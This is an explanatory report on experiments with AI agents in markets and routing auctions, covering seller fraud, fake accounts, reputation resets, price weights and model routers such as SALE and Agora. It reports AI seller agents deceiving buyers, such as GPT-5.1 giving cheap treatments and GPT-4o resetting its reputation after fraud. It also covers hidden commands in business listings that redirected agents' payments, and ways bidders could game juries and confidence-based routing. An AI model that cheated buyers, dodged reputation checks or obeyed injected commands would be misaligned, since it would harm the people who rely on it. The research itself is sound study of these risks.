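In theory, either of two rules solves the problem. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem. It still charges the higher price every time, but competition lowers that price to 5. Under verifiability, the buyer can check which treatment it received and pays the price for it. A seller prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup, so buyers should look for sellers whose markups are equal. Competition leads to prices of 3 and 7, each 1 above cost. Buyers expect to gain 5 under either rule.

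### What the GPT-5.1 agents did

Erlei and Meub first ran single-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and seller instructions. With neither liability nor verifiability, sellers without a stated aim asked an average of about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. A buyer who expected the usual cheating would lose 3 at those prices, and no buyer entered. Under liability, the same sellers asked 8 for either treatment, well above the predicted 5. Every buyer still entered, with a guaranteed gain of about 2.

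The results under verifiability suggest that buyers looked at how high the prices were and ignored what they implied about the sellers' incentives. Sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff set prices of 5 and 9, a markup of 3 on each treatment, so they had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one. Honest treatment at those prices would have given buyers 3 on average, yet no buyers entered. Sellers without a stated aim set prices of 4 and 7. Their markup was larger on the cheap treatment, so buyers could expect to receive it every time and gain only 1, less than by staying out, yet all the buyers entered. Buyers were lucky to avoid the sellers with equal markups, since cheating was widespread among those sellers too.

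In longer markets of 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices early and most buyers began to trade. Erlei and Meub compare these markets with a 2011 experiment on human subjects by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table shows the percentage of big problems that received only the cheap treatment. The last four columns differ in the aim stated in the GPT-5.1 sellers' instructions.

| Rules | Humans | No stated aim | Own payoff | Fairness to the buyer | Joint payoff |
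|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Reputation | 64 | 87 | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 53 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 36 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 13 |

Verifiability and reputation both made human sellers more honest. Among GPT-5.1 sellers without a stated aim, verifiability alone had no effect, and reputation had a modest effect only when sellers could also overcharge.

Buyers in the GPT-5.1 markets paid less than human buyers, but the lower prices did not make up for the cheating. With neither rule, sellers without a stated aim received an average of 4.66, compared with 5.35 in the human markets. At that price, a buyer who is almost certain to get the cheap treatment can expect to gain 0.34, compared with 1.6 from staying out. Buyers also tended to choose the same sellers. A seller with any customers had three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the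 human markets.

The results for total income are less reliable than those for cheating. Erlei and Meub report that verifiability lowered income for sellers without a stated aim, and that reputation raised income for these sellers but lowered it for those maximising their own payoff. However, when almost everyone gets the cheap treatment, income depends mainly on how many problems are small. The reported averages imply that, without reputation, about 63% of the problems treated by sellers without a stated aim were small in the unregulated market and about 40% were small under verifiability, although the design called for half. The share of small problems also moved in the same direction as income in both reputation comparisons, so the mix of problems could explain most of these differences.

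### Honest sellers and private memories

Instructions to care about the buyer nearly eliminated under-treatment, but they are a poor safeguard in a real marketplace because the seller's owner writes them and buyers normally cannot read them. Erlei's earlier experiment, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), suggests that publishing the instructions could help. Human sellers who cared about buyers could outcompete selfish ones by letting a language model with a publicly known objective make their decisions. When the objective was hidden, human buyers trusted language models less than they trusted human sellers.

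Generous GPT-5.1 sellers made no profit in the 16-round markets with neither rule. Those that maximised the joint payoff lost an average of 0.8 per round, and those that aimed for fairness broke even. Both kinds made a profit under verifiability. But every market contained only one kind of seller, so none of these results shows whether an honest seller could survive among dishonest ones.

The evidence on reputation is limited because reputation in these markets was private. Sellers kept the same name for all 16 rounds, so a buyer could remember how each one had treated it, but it never learned how they had treated the other three buyers. Cheating one buyer therefore did not hurt a seller's reputation with the others. A single failure proved that the seller had cheated, since the expensive treatment always works, but buyers still returned to cheats when prices were low enough. A public reputation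 score like Acea's carries over to every new contract, so the failure of private memories is weak evidence against it.

Outcome-contingent payment, in which buyers pay only if the treatment succeeds, would also work in theory, although Erlei and Meub did not test it. Suppose the price is 5. A seller facing a big problem loses 2 with the cheap treatment and 1 with the expensive one, so it chooses the expensive one. It earns 3 on each small problem, for an average profit of 1. This matches the predicted result under liability. The buyer needs to know only whether the problem is gone, but the scheme would not work for a repair that fails months later.

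### One seller behind many accounts

Public scores also have a weakness, because a seller can abandon a bad one. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studies this with a "Lemon Market" in which 12 seller accounts offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party secretly runs zero, three, six or nine of the accounts. It sells only cars in poor condition but advertises them as better, using several writing styles so that its listings don't look alike. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, while cars in good condition usually sell for $27,500 to $40,000.

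Each buyer sees five randomly chosen listings per round, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation score, and can buy at most one car. A buyer who buys one then learns its true condition and can vote on the seller. The reputation score is the share of positive votes among the last ten. New accounts start at 0.8, and when a false account's score falls below 0.3, its owner replaces it with a new account.

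In a study published in May 2026, Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as buyers, with Gemini 3 Flash as all the sellers and three runs per setting. The dishonest party took less than 5% of sales revenue with three false accounts and between 10% and 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers became more cautious, and the number of bids fell from about ten per round to six.

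Honest sellers kept almost perfect scores, while the false accounts' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues note that buyers did not use this gap consistently. Buyers still avoided many of the bad listings, since nine false accounts made up three quarters of the sellers but took at most 17% of the revenue.

False accounts can also crowd out honest sellers. If twelve accounts have one listing each, a random sample of five listings will include none from an honest seller about 16% of the time when nine accounts are false, and less than 1% of the time when six are.

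A buyer that accepted only scores above 0.9 would have avoided most of the fraud, but it would also have rejected every honest newcomer. Because new accounts start at 0.8, a seller with a bad score has a reason to abandon its account and open another. Under AI-Work's standard scoring rule, a seller that replaced a score of 0.3 with 0.8 could charge 4.4 times as much and still tie with the same rival. A low starting score would remove that advantage, but it would make it even harder for honest newcomers, like those in Pallais's experiment, to get their first jobs.

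### Sceptical instructions and training

Karten and colleagues then gave Gemini buyers a list of typical prices for each condition, warned them that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's score and their own past purchases. With six false accounts in the market, these instructions reduced the dishonest party's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even on average. The remaining losses may have arisen because checking prices does not expose a poor car described and priced as a good one.

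Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for avoiding false accounts, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. During training, they raised the number of false accounts from three to about seven. The model's detection rate rose slightly, from 88% to 92%, although the task had become harder, and it bought from false accounts 11% of the time. The trained model outranked 19 others on a combined score, but that score also reflects pricing decisions in a different market, so it does not measure fraud detection alone.

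### Making a new identity expensive

A reputation deters cheating only if losing it costs the seller more than cheating brings in. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation may not deter AI agents, because a seller can cheat, drop its identity and return under a new one. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting payments to untrusted agents, reports that blockchain-based markets had already registered more than 550,000 AI-agent identities by October 2026.

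*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers could reset their reputation. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. The platform fixed the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and low-quality goods cost $2. A seller therefore earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale, but $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off.

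Sellers reset their reputations 10.6 times per run. In separate interviews, Lei and colleagues asked them to imagine that past fraud had ruined their ratings, and they chose a reset 63% of the time. GPT-4o will therefore use a reset when the market offers one, but these results don't show whether ratings would have deterred cheating without resets. Buyers had more money than there were goods to buy, so every listing sold regardless of the seller's rating. Prices were fixed, so the simulation also cannot show how buyers trade price against quality.

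With the same numbers, a new account would have to cost more than $38 to deter sellers from cheating and starting again. A seller could spend $18 per round, enough to make four high-quality items for an honest profit of $16 or nine low-quality ones for a dishonest profit of $54. If buyers refused to deal with anyone who had a bad rating, a seller could still cheat for one round, open a new account and do it again, making $38 more each round than an honest seller before paying for the account. An honest newcomer would need more than two rounds of sales to recover such a fee.

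A deposit can be cheaper for honest sellers because they get it back. In another version of the market, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. If the challenged claim was false, the seller lost the stake, which turned a $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when *p* is more than a quarter. Unlike a rating, the deposit deters cheating even in the last round, and sellers can't avoid it by opening a new account.

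When sellers could stake deposits, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. But staking was voluntary, and a dishonest seller could sell everything without a deposit, so incentives alone cannot explain the drop. Merely mentioning deposits may have made GPT-4o more honest.

Cheating also varied greatly between versions of the simulation. When sellers received a message about rising fees, a price war or a loan payment they could not yet cover, deceptive sales averaged only seven to ten per run, even without deposits. In the price-war version, deposits reduced the average only from 9.8 to 8.0.

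Another approach is to give less weight to ratings from strangers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) computes a seller's rating from payment records, starting from sellers the buyer already trusts and following payments through other buyers and sellers. One of its methods treats these payments like pipes of limited capacity and measures how much could flow from the trusted group to the seller. A cheat can create a thousand accounts that pay one another, but this adds no capacity between them and the trusted group.

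Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 66 million payments by AI agents over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. But when payments are this small, that may not be much money, and an attacker might spend it to win one large job. An honest newcomer with no link to the buyer's trusted group also faces a cold start.

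### Taking the first offer

Buyers' agents can also choose badly when nobody cheats, as Bansal, Hua and colleagues found in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation by Microsoft. To order meals or hire contractors for their customers, agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay for one. An order is worth twice the average price of the items if it meets all the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and worth nothing otherwise.

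Choosing by price alone does badly here. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so a complete order is worth $40 to the customer. A restaurant that charges $16 but lacks the required outdoor seating leaves the customer $16 worse off, while one that charges $22 and meets every requirement leaves the customer $18 better off. The commercial models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, all did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, regardless of the other requirements. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared.

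The same models strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smaller for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. If buyers behave this way, a business gains more by replying faster than by improving its offer. These figures do not measure how much buyers lost, since a buyer who takes the first of several equally good proposals loses nothing and saves time.

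More choice also left customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals arrived early and won. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

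Some models were also easy to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

### The buyer's model sets the price weight

A buyer that lets a language model choose among bids also adopts the weight that model gives to price, usually without knowing what it is. In September 2026, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured this weight by giving 28 models the same 3,600 choices between New York hotels and estimating what drove their decisions. GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose rooms that averaged $393.

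Even models from the same family weighted price differently. For a room at about $250, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that switched its purchasing agent from GPT-5.4 to Nano to save money would give quality almost five times as much weight relative to price. Larger models applied their preferences more consistently, but size did not predict whether a model favoured low prices or high quality.

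Instructions can change how much weight a model gives to price, but only to a limited extent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 48% of the time, and only 70% of the time when instructed to put price first. A buyer that wants a particular price weight should therefore test the model on sample bids.

Five of Kireyev's 28 models, all small, chose the first hotel on the list in 88% to 100% of tasks, so they can't be said to have a price weight. Order can also affect larger models' choices, and not always in the same direction. In *Advertising to Agents* (May 2026), agents chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude picked it 21% of the time.

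Sellers can exploit a model's preferences without lowering their prices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two matching products and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of these sentences each got the product chosen at least 95% of the time, but the price increases they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The October 2026 study covered seven models and relied most heavily on GPT-4o. In an auction with written proposals, an unverified boast could thus help a seller win as a discount would, but without saving the buyer any money.

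### From posted prices to sealed bids

None of these markets is an auction with a published scoring rule. In most of them, sellers or the platform post prices, though agents in Magentic Marketplace can negotiate. The market studied by Erlei and Meub comes closest to an auction, because sellers set prices without seeing one another's and each buyer then picks a seller. It works like a beauty contest with sealed bids, except that one seller can serve all four buyers. Its main finding, that price competition does not stop a winner from delivering less than the buyer paid for, should therefore apply to such auctions too. Hosts of AI models can underdeliver in much the same way by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the buyer chose.

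The bias towards early proposals should matter less in a sealed-bid auction, where the buyer opens all bids together after a deadline. Sealed bids also prevent an opening offer from influencing the other bids. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a September experiment in which OpenAI and Google models acted as buyers and sellers and posted offers openly. The first offer drew later ones towards it, even those from the other side of the market. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3 Pro, found that opening offers also influenced the final terms in one-on-one bargaining over supply contracts. The effect on payments was strong when the buyer made the first offer and weaker when the seller did.

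When a language model picks the winner, the order in which bids are listed can still sway its choice. Shuffling the bids and asking the model again would reveal this, and having the platform pick the winner by a fixed formula would avoid it. Boasts would not affect the formula either, as long as its quality score does not depend on the text of the proposals.

A formula does not protect the buyer from false identities, because it relies on the reputation scores it receives. An auction that ranks every bid at least prevents false accounts from hiding honest ones, as they can when buyers see a random sample of listings. But if a language model has to read every bid, a large number of bids could cause the same trouble as a long list of search results. A refundable deposit for each bid would discourage such flooding, but it would also burden small honest sellers somewhat.

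A second market in *Agent Bazaar* shows how language models behave as sellers when only price matters. Five firms sell identical goods for up to 365 days, and each customer buys from the cheapest firm it sees. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of the firms run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. These firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged about three and a half times cost. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and prices settled at about twice cost.

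Telling firms never to sell below cost helped when customers compared few firms. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had been told this. The risk of failure is smaller in a task auction, because a bidder pays for most of the work only after winning, whereas these firms bought stock in advance and paid fixed daily costs. But an agent that bids below cost still loses money on every job it wins, and if it drives out its rivals, the buyer may pay more later.

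## Auctions that route work among one owner's models

A company that runs several AI models can use an auction among them as a router, the software that decides which model handles each task. The models keep no profits and pay no penalties, so they gain nothing from false bids. The company still has to predict which model will do a job well, and a model's honest estimate of its own ability can be wrong.

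How much a router can save depends on how far the cheap models lag behind the expensive ones. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. The smallest costs $0.05 per million tokens and the largest $0.36. The 753 test tasks involved web searches or coding and would take a person between a few seconds and an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model's success rate was 87% of the largest model's in search and 92% in coding. On the hardest tasks, those ratios fell to 25% and 17%.

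### Plans as bids

To judge a task's difficulty before anyone attempts it, Alazraki and colleagues ask each model for a short plan and treat the plan as its bid. They call the method SALE. It estimates the cost of using a model as:

*w* × token price × length of the plan

Here *w* is a tuned weight. A long plan suggests a long job, though the correlation between the two was only about 0.4.

SALE estimates a plan's value by adding a measure of entropy to a jury's score. The jury is made up of the same four models, which score every plan from 0 to 5, including their own. Entropy is high when the model had many plausible choices for each next token as it wrote the plan. Alazraki and colleagues take high entropy as a sign that a plan is informative and not repetitive. It could also mean that the model was unsure what to do, but success rates fell by about two percentage points when they left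 entropy out.

The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Any model cheaper than the winner can then revise its plan after seeing up to eight pairs of winning and losing plans from similar past tasks. If a revised plan scores better than the provisional winner, the cheaper model gets the job.

Suppose the smallest model writes a plan of 200 tokens and the largest writes one of 150. At the models' token prices, these plans come to 10 and 54 millionths of a dollar, which a weight of 0.1 converts to costs of 1 and 5.4. If the plans' values are 7 and 12, their scores (cost minus value) are −6 and −6.6, and the largest model is ahead because the lowest score wins. The smallest model then expands its plan to 240 tokens, which raises its cost to 1.2 and its value to 8. Its score falls to −6.8, so it wins.

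The memory of past auctions records which plans won, but not whether they worked. Alazraki and colleagues chose this because finished work often can't be checked reliably. As a result, a bad plan that the jury liked can become an example for later bidders.

### What SALE saved

The table compares SALE with the largest model and four other routers. Three of the routers choose a model from the task description alone. The fourth, FrugalGPT, runs one model after another until a checker accepts an answer. Prices are averages per million tokens.

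| Method | Search: success, price | Coding: success, price |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 63.8%, $0.36 | 58.4%, $0.36 |
| Willingness-to-Pay | 62.4%, $0.32 | 50.1%, $0.11 |
| CARROT | 61.3%, $0.28 | 57.1%, $0.31 |
| TensorOpera Router | 63.0%, $0.33 | 58.4%, $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0%, $0.51 | 50.4%, $0.57 |
| SALE without revised plans | 66.4%, $0.24 | 59.9%, $0.27 |
| SALE | 67.3%, $0.21 | 61.1%, $0.27 |
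| Perfect choice of model | 77.9%, $0.07 | 68.4%, $0.08 |

SALE did better than the largest model because smaller models sometimes succeeded where the largest one failed. The largest model was more likely to answer from memory instead of searching, or to skip a basic check, and these habits often showed in its plan.

The gains amount to about 12 more search tasks and 11 more coding tasks. Alazraki and colleagues found them statistically significant, but their tests compare five runs through the same tasks in different orders, so the tests do not measure how much the gains would vary with a different set of tasks.

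The comparison also favours SALE over routers that learn from examples, because every method had the same small set of practice tasks, only 68 for search and 88 for coding, and most were easy. The Willingness-to-Pay router bases each choice on the 50 most similar practice tasks, which for search is most of the set. It might have done much better with thousands of examples.

The prices leave out how many tokens each model used, so they do not show the cost of each task. Larger models tended to use fewer tokens on easy tasks, so SALE probably saved less on those tasks than the prices suggest. Running the auction used less than 1% of all tokens.

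SALE also often chose a larger model than the task needed. When it chose the largest model for a search task, the smallest would have succeeded 61% of the time. As the memory of past auctions grew, the smallest model's overall share of the work rose from 3.7% to 11.1% in search and from 1.4% to 5.3% in coding.

### Confidence as a bid

A router can also ask each model how likely it is to succeed. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, do this for each step of a problem. A language model first splits the problem into at most four steps, unless the test already comes in parts. Each candidate model then reports its confidence, and Agora adjusts this figure for past errors before computing a score:

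confidenceᵞ − *β* × cost

The cost is a number between 0 and 1 that combines a model's price and speed. *β* is the price weight. The exponent *γ* is at most 1, and smaller values shrink the differences between models that are all fairly confident.

Suppose a strong model has an adjusted confidence of 81% and a cost of 0.8, while a cheaper one has an adjusted confidence of 64% and a cost of 0.2. With *γ* = 0.5, their confidence terms are 0.9 and 0.8.

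| *β* | Strong model's score | Cheap model's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.800 | Strong |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Strong |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Cheap |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Cheap |

The winner changes when *β* is about 0.17. With *γ* = 1, it would change at about 0.28, so the strong model would still win at *β* = 0.2. A low *γ* therefore also favours cheap models. It makes the auction less sensitive to small errors in the estimates but can undervalue reliability. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% cuts failures by four fifths, yet at *γ* = 0.5 it adds only 0.02 to the score.

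Agora's formula ranks models by expected surplus if *γ* is 1, cost includes only money, and *β* falls as the value of the step rises. But Agora uses the same *β* for every step, so it has the same weakness as other formulas with fixed weights.

### Correcting overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. If it succeeds on only 60% of them, a simple correction is to treat a report of 80% as 60%. Agora learns such corrections from public test questions, separately for each group of similar tasks. For one version of Grok 4.1, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 22 percentage points to 2.

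Calibration matters more in an auction than in ordinary use because the auction selects the highest reported confidence. If two models are equally good, the overconfident one gets the job. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in July 2026 on five tests, two of which involve images. The table gives the success rates of the stronger single model and of the auction with raw and with calibrated confidence.

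| Test | Single model | Raw confidence | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (figures in papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

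With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests.

Some of the gains with calibrated confidence are less impressive than they look. The improvement on AIME is about one problem out of 30, and the single-model result comes from another organisation's evaluation. The MMLU-Pro result depends on giving Agora the correct answers as it went along so that it could update its corrections. Without those answers, Agora scored 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for the strong model using the same planning step and no auction.

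On SciCode, Agora did slightly worse than a cascade, which scored 45.4%. The cascade sends the same question to a weaker model three times and uses a stronger model if the answers disagree. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Agora's corrections did not transfer well because they came from competitive programming.

Agora helped most on SPIQA, where it paired Grok 4.1 Fast, which was better at finding the right figure, with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which was better at reasoning about it. The auction gave Grok 81% of the search steps and Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps. The other pairs were Grok 4.1 with gpt-oss-20b on AIME and with GPT-5 mini on SciCode, and Mistral Small 3.2 with Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

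The main results use a *β* of 0.001, so price hardly affects them. Only MathVision shows the trade-off. Raising *β* from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 22% to 37% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. At 0.5, the cheaper model did 79% of the work and accuracy fell to 51%, almost as low as that model's accuracy alone.

### Well calibrated but uninformative

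Suppose two models each solve half of all tasks, but different halves. If both always report a 50% chance of success, they are perfectly calibrated, but their reports give no basis for choosing between them. To be useful, a model's reports have to differ between the tasks it can do and those it can't.

Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models a summary of the models' own past results. The models' average forecast of success rose from 73% to 81%, close to their actual success rate of 79%. But the average profit in simulated auctions fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, far below what perfect forecasts would have earned. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but contained little information about individual tasks.

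They also ran a real auction among the same models on 50 software-repair tasks, allowing a second model to try if the first failed. As in SALE and Agora, one operator ran every model and paid the costs. The auction solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made both attempts. A repeat of the auction solved only 23, mainly because the overconfident Gemini 3 Pro Preview won more jobs. When GPT-5.2-pro assigned the work directly, the models solved 27, and an auction that gave models their past results solved 28. The two runs of the same auction differed by six tasks, as much as the best and worst methods did, so the experiment cannot rank the methods.

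### Adding payments and profit

Some routers are meant for models with different owners, which requires payments. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform for a network of independent agents. The platform matches many requests to many agents at once. It predicts quality, delay and cost for every possible match and updates its predictions after each job.

IEMAS also considers which agent handled the earlier part of a conversation. That agent can reuse stored calculations, so it may be the cheapest choice even if its list price is higher. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this with small Llama 3 and Qwen models. On one set of conversations, IEMAS reused 80% of the stored material, compared with 53% for the best rival router. They report a 35% cost saving there, but the saving falls to 27% when IEMAS is compared with a cheaper router in their results. IEMAS saved 16%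 on multi-step questions and cost 3% more than the cheapest rival on a second set of conversations.

Each client in IEMAS pays the cost of its job plus whatever other clients lose because of it. Suppose an agent has room for one request, which costs 10 to serve, and two clients value the service at 50 and 30. The first client gets the slot and pays 30, which is the cost of 10 plus the surplus of 20 that the other client would have gained. The first client would pay the same price if it claimed a higher value.

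Liu and colleagues prove that clients do best by reporting their true values. They do not prove the same for agents, whose costs they assume are accurate because the platform calculates them from token counts. However, an agent paid by the token could still give needlessly long answers.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents try to make a profit. Each agent buys a partly finished task, improves it and sells it to the next. The last one collects the reward for a correct result.

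Suppose a correct report earns 100. A writing agent must spend 20 to turn collected evidence into a report, so it bids 70 for the evidence, which would leave it a profit of 10. A research agent must spend 30 to collect the evidence and can sell it for 70, so it can pay up to 40 for the original question. It bids 35, which would leave it a profit of 5.

This works only if agents compete at each step. If there is one writing agent, it can bid 1 for the evidence. The research agent then loses money and leaves, and the writing agent has nothing to buy. Gemp and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated chain of translators. With one agent per step, the market collapsed unless the platform paid subsidies. It worked with four agents per step under every bidding method they tried.

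An October 2026 test of the idea used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents that bought evidence from several publishers and sold answers. The language models did the work, while small neural networks learned how much to bid. The table compares this market with single agents that planned all the steps themselves.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per task, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.03 |
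| Market, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 0.10 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.06 |

The market came close to the larger model's success rate at about a tenth of the cost, but with a different learning method for the bids, it succeeded only 40% of the time. On another set of questions, it matched a single Flash-Lite agent, at 85%, but cost about eight times as much. The agents set their own prices, but the platform still had to help predict quality, and most of that cost came from the central language model that rated how useful each agent would be at every step.

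### If outside companies owned the bidders

SALE and Agora would be much less reliable if the bidders belonged to companies that earned money by winning. In SALE, a company could train its model to write plans the jury likes, whether or not the model can carry them out. The revision step already encourages this, because it shows models which plans won, not which ones worked. For example, 41% of the revised coding plans that won had added more systematic testing. Promising tests in a plan takes little effort, much like using AI to write proposals on freelance sites.

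The other parts of SALE's score are also easy to manipulate. A company could submit a short plan to appear cheap, then do a long job and bill for every token. It could raise the entropy by making its model choose words more randomly. Because the entropy is calculated from data inside the model, the company could even report a false figure.

Peer scores create a conflict of interest, as in the earlier example of an agent that won a job by rating its rival at 0%. The auction needs jurors that no bidder owns, because even if it ignored the models' scores for their own plans, each model could still mark down its rivals. Dropping the jury would be a poor substitute, since doing so cut SALE's success rate in search to 63.7%, no better than using the largest model every time.

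SALE's memory also requires companies to share their winning plans with competitors, which they might refuse to do. That would matter less, because even without revised plans, SALE had a higher success rate than the largest model at a lower price.

Agora's corrections would work on a model that had always exaggerated, but not on one that started exaggerating after the corrections were set. Suppose a model reports 60% on half its tasks and 90% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. Once Agora accepts these reports as accurate, the owner can have the model report 90% on everything. If Agora keeps updating its corrections from results, it will eventually treat 90% as 75%, but the reports will still not show which tasks the model does well. Where nobody checks the work, Agora has no results to update from.

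The usual remedy is a payment rule that depends on the result and rewards honest forecasts. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) assumes from the start that bidders are outside providers, who bid before the buyer assigns a query and are paid after the answer is evaluated. SALE and Agora would need both a payment rule and an evaluator that the bidders cannot influence.

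## Hosts of the same AI model: routing by price and paying for results

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so several companies often sell access to the same one at different prices. Unlike the models in SALE and Agora, these hosts keep their profits, which gives each a reason to spend less on a request than its customers expect.

OpenRouter routes each request it receives to one of the hosts in this market, which post prices per million tokens. This is not a formal auction, because hosts do not bid for individual requests, but OpenRouter still has to decide how much a low price should count.

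### Dividing requests by price

In mid-October 2026, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* gave a formula for choosing among hosts of the same model. The router sets aside hosts that had significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by 1/price², and keeps the remaining hosts as fallbacks.

The table applies the formula to OpenRouter's own example of three hosts.

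| Host | Price | Weight | Share of requests if all are stable | Share if B has outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1 | 73% | 90% |
| B | $2 | 1/4 | 18% | Last fallback |
| C | $3 | 1/9 | 8% | 10% |

With all three stable, buyers pay an average of $1.35, compared with $1 if every request went to A.

The formula also penalizes high prices only mildly. A host with a small share of requests loses only about 2% of them when it raises its price by 1%. If nothing else affected demand, its most profitable price would be about twice its cost, and five identical hosts would each charge about 2.7 times cost. In practice, buyers can limit these markups by setting a maximum price, telling OpenRouter to use the cheapest host, or switching to another model.

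The formula may be out of date. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* described default routing as a balance between each host's "measured price" and its speed and reliability, but gave no weights.

### Quality checks before price

A price formula with an outage filter does not measure answer quality. In March 2026, OpenRouter added a quality check for requests that include tools, which are functions an AI agent can call, such as a database search. The check uses each host's speed, the share of its tool calls that are valid, and its scores on two benchmarks, one about airline customer service and one about graduate-level science (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*).

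Hosts that do unusually badly on any of these measures go to the back of the queue. Hosts with too little data, such as newcomers, rank above them but below proven hosts. Within each group, the usual order by price and speed applies. This is close to a lowest-price rule with a minimum quality check, and a host gains little by doing much better than the minimum.

OpenRouter originally compared each host with others currently serving the same model, so if most had lowered their quality, none would have stood out. By November it was using fixed benchmark thresholds, set two standard deviations below the median score from roughly the first 21 days of testing. But Oliva notes that hosts vary most just after a model's release, while they are still fixing bugs in their software, so a threshold based on early scores could be lenient. With a median of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, for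 example, the threshold would be 74%, and a cheap host scoring 75% would compete on equal terms with one scoring 85%.

Oliva reports large improvements from roughly the first two days of wider use. The rate of invalid tool calls fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to about 1%. It fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b and by only 16% for DeepSeek V3.2, though DeepSeek's score on the airline benchmark rose from 69% to 74%. All four models now have newer competitors.

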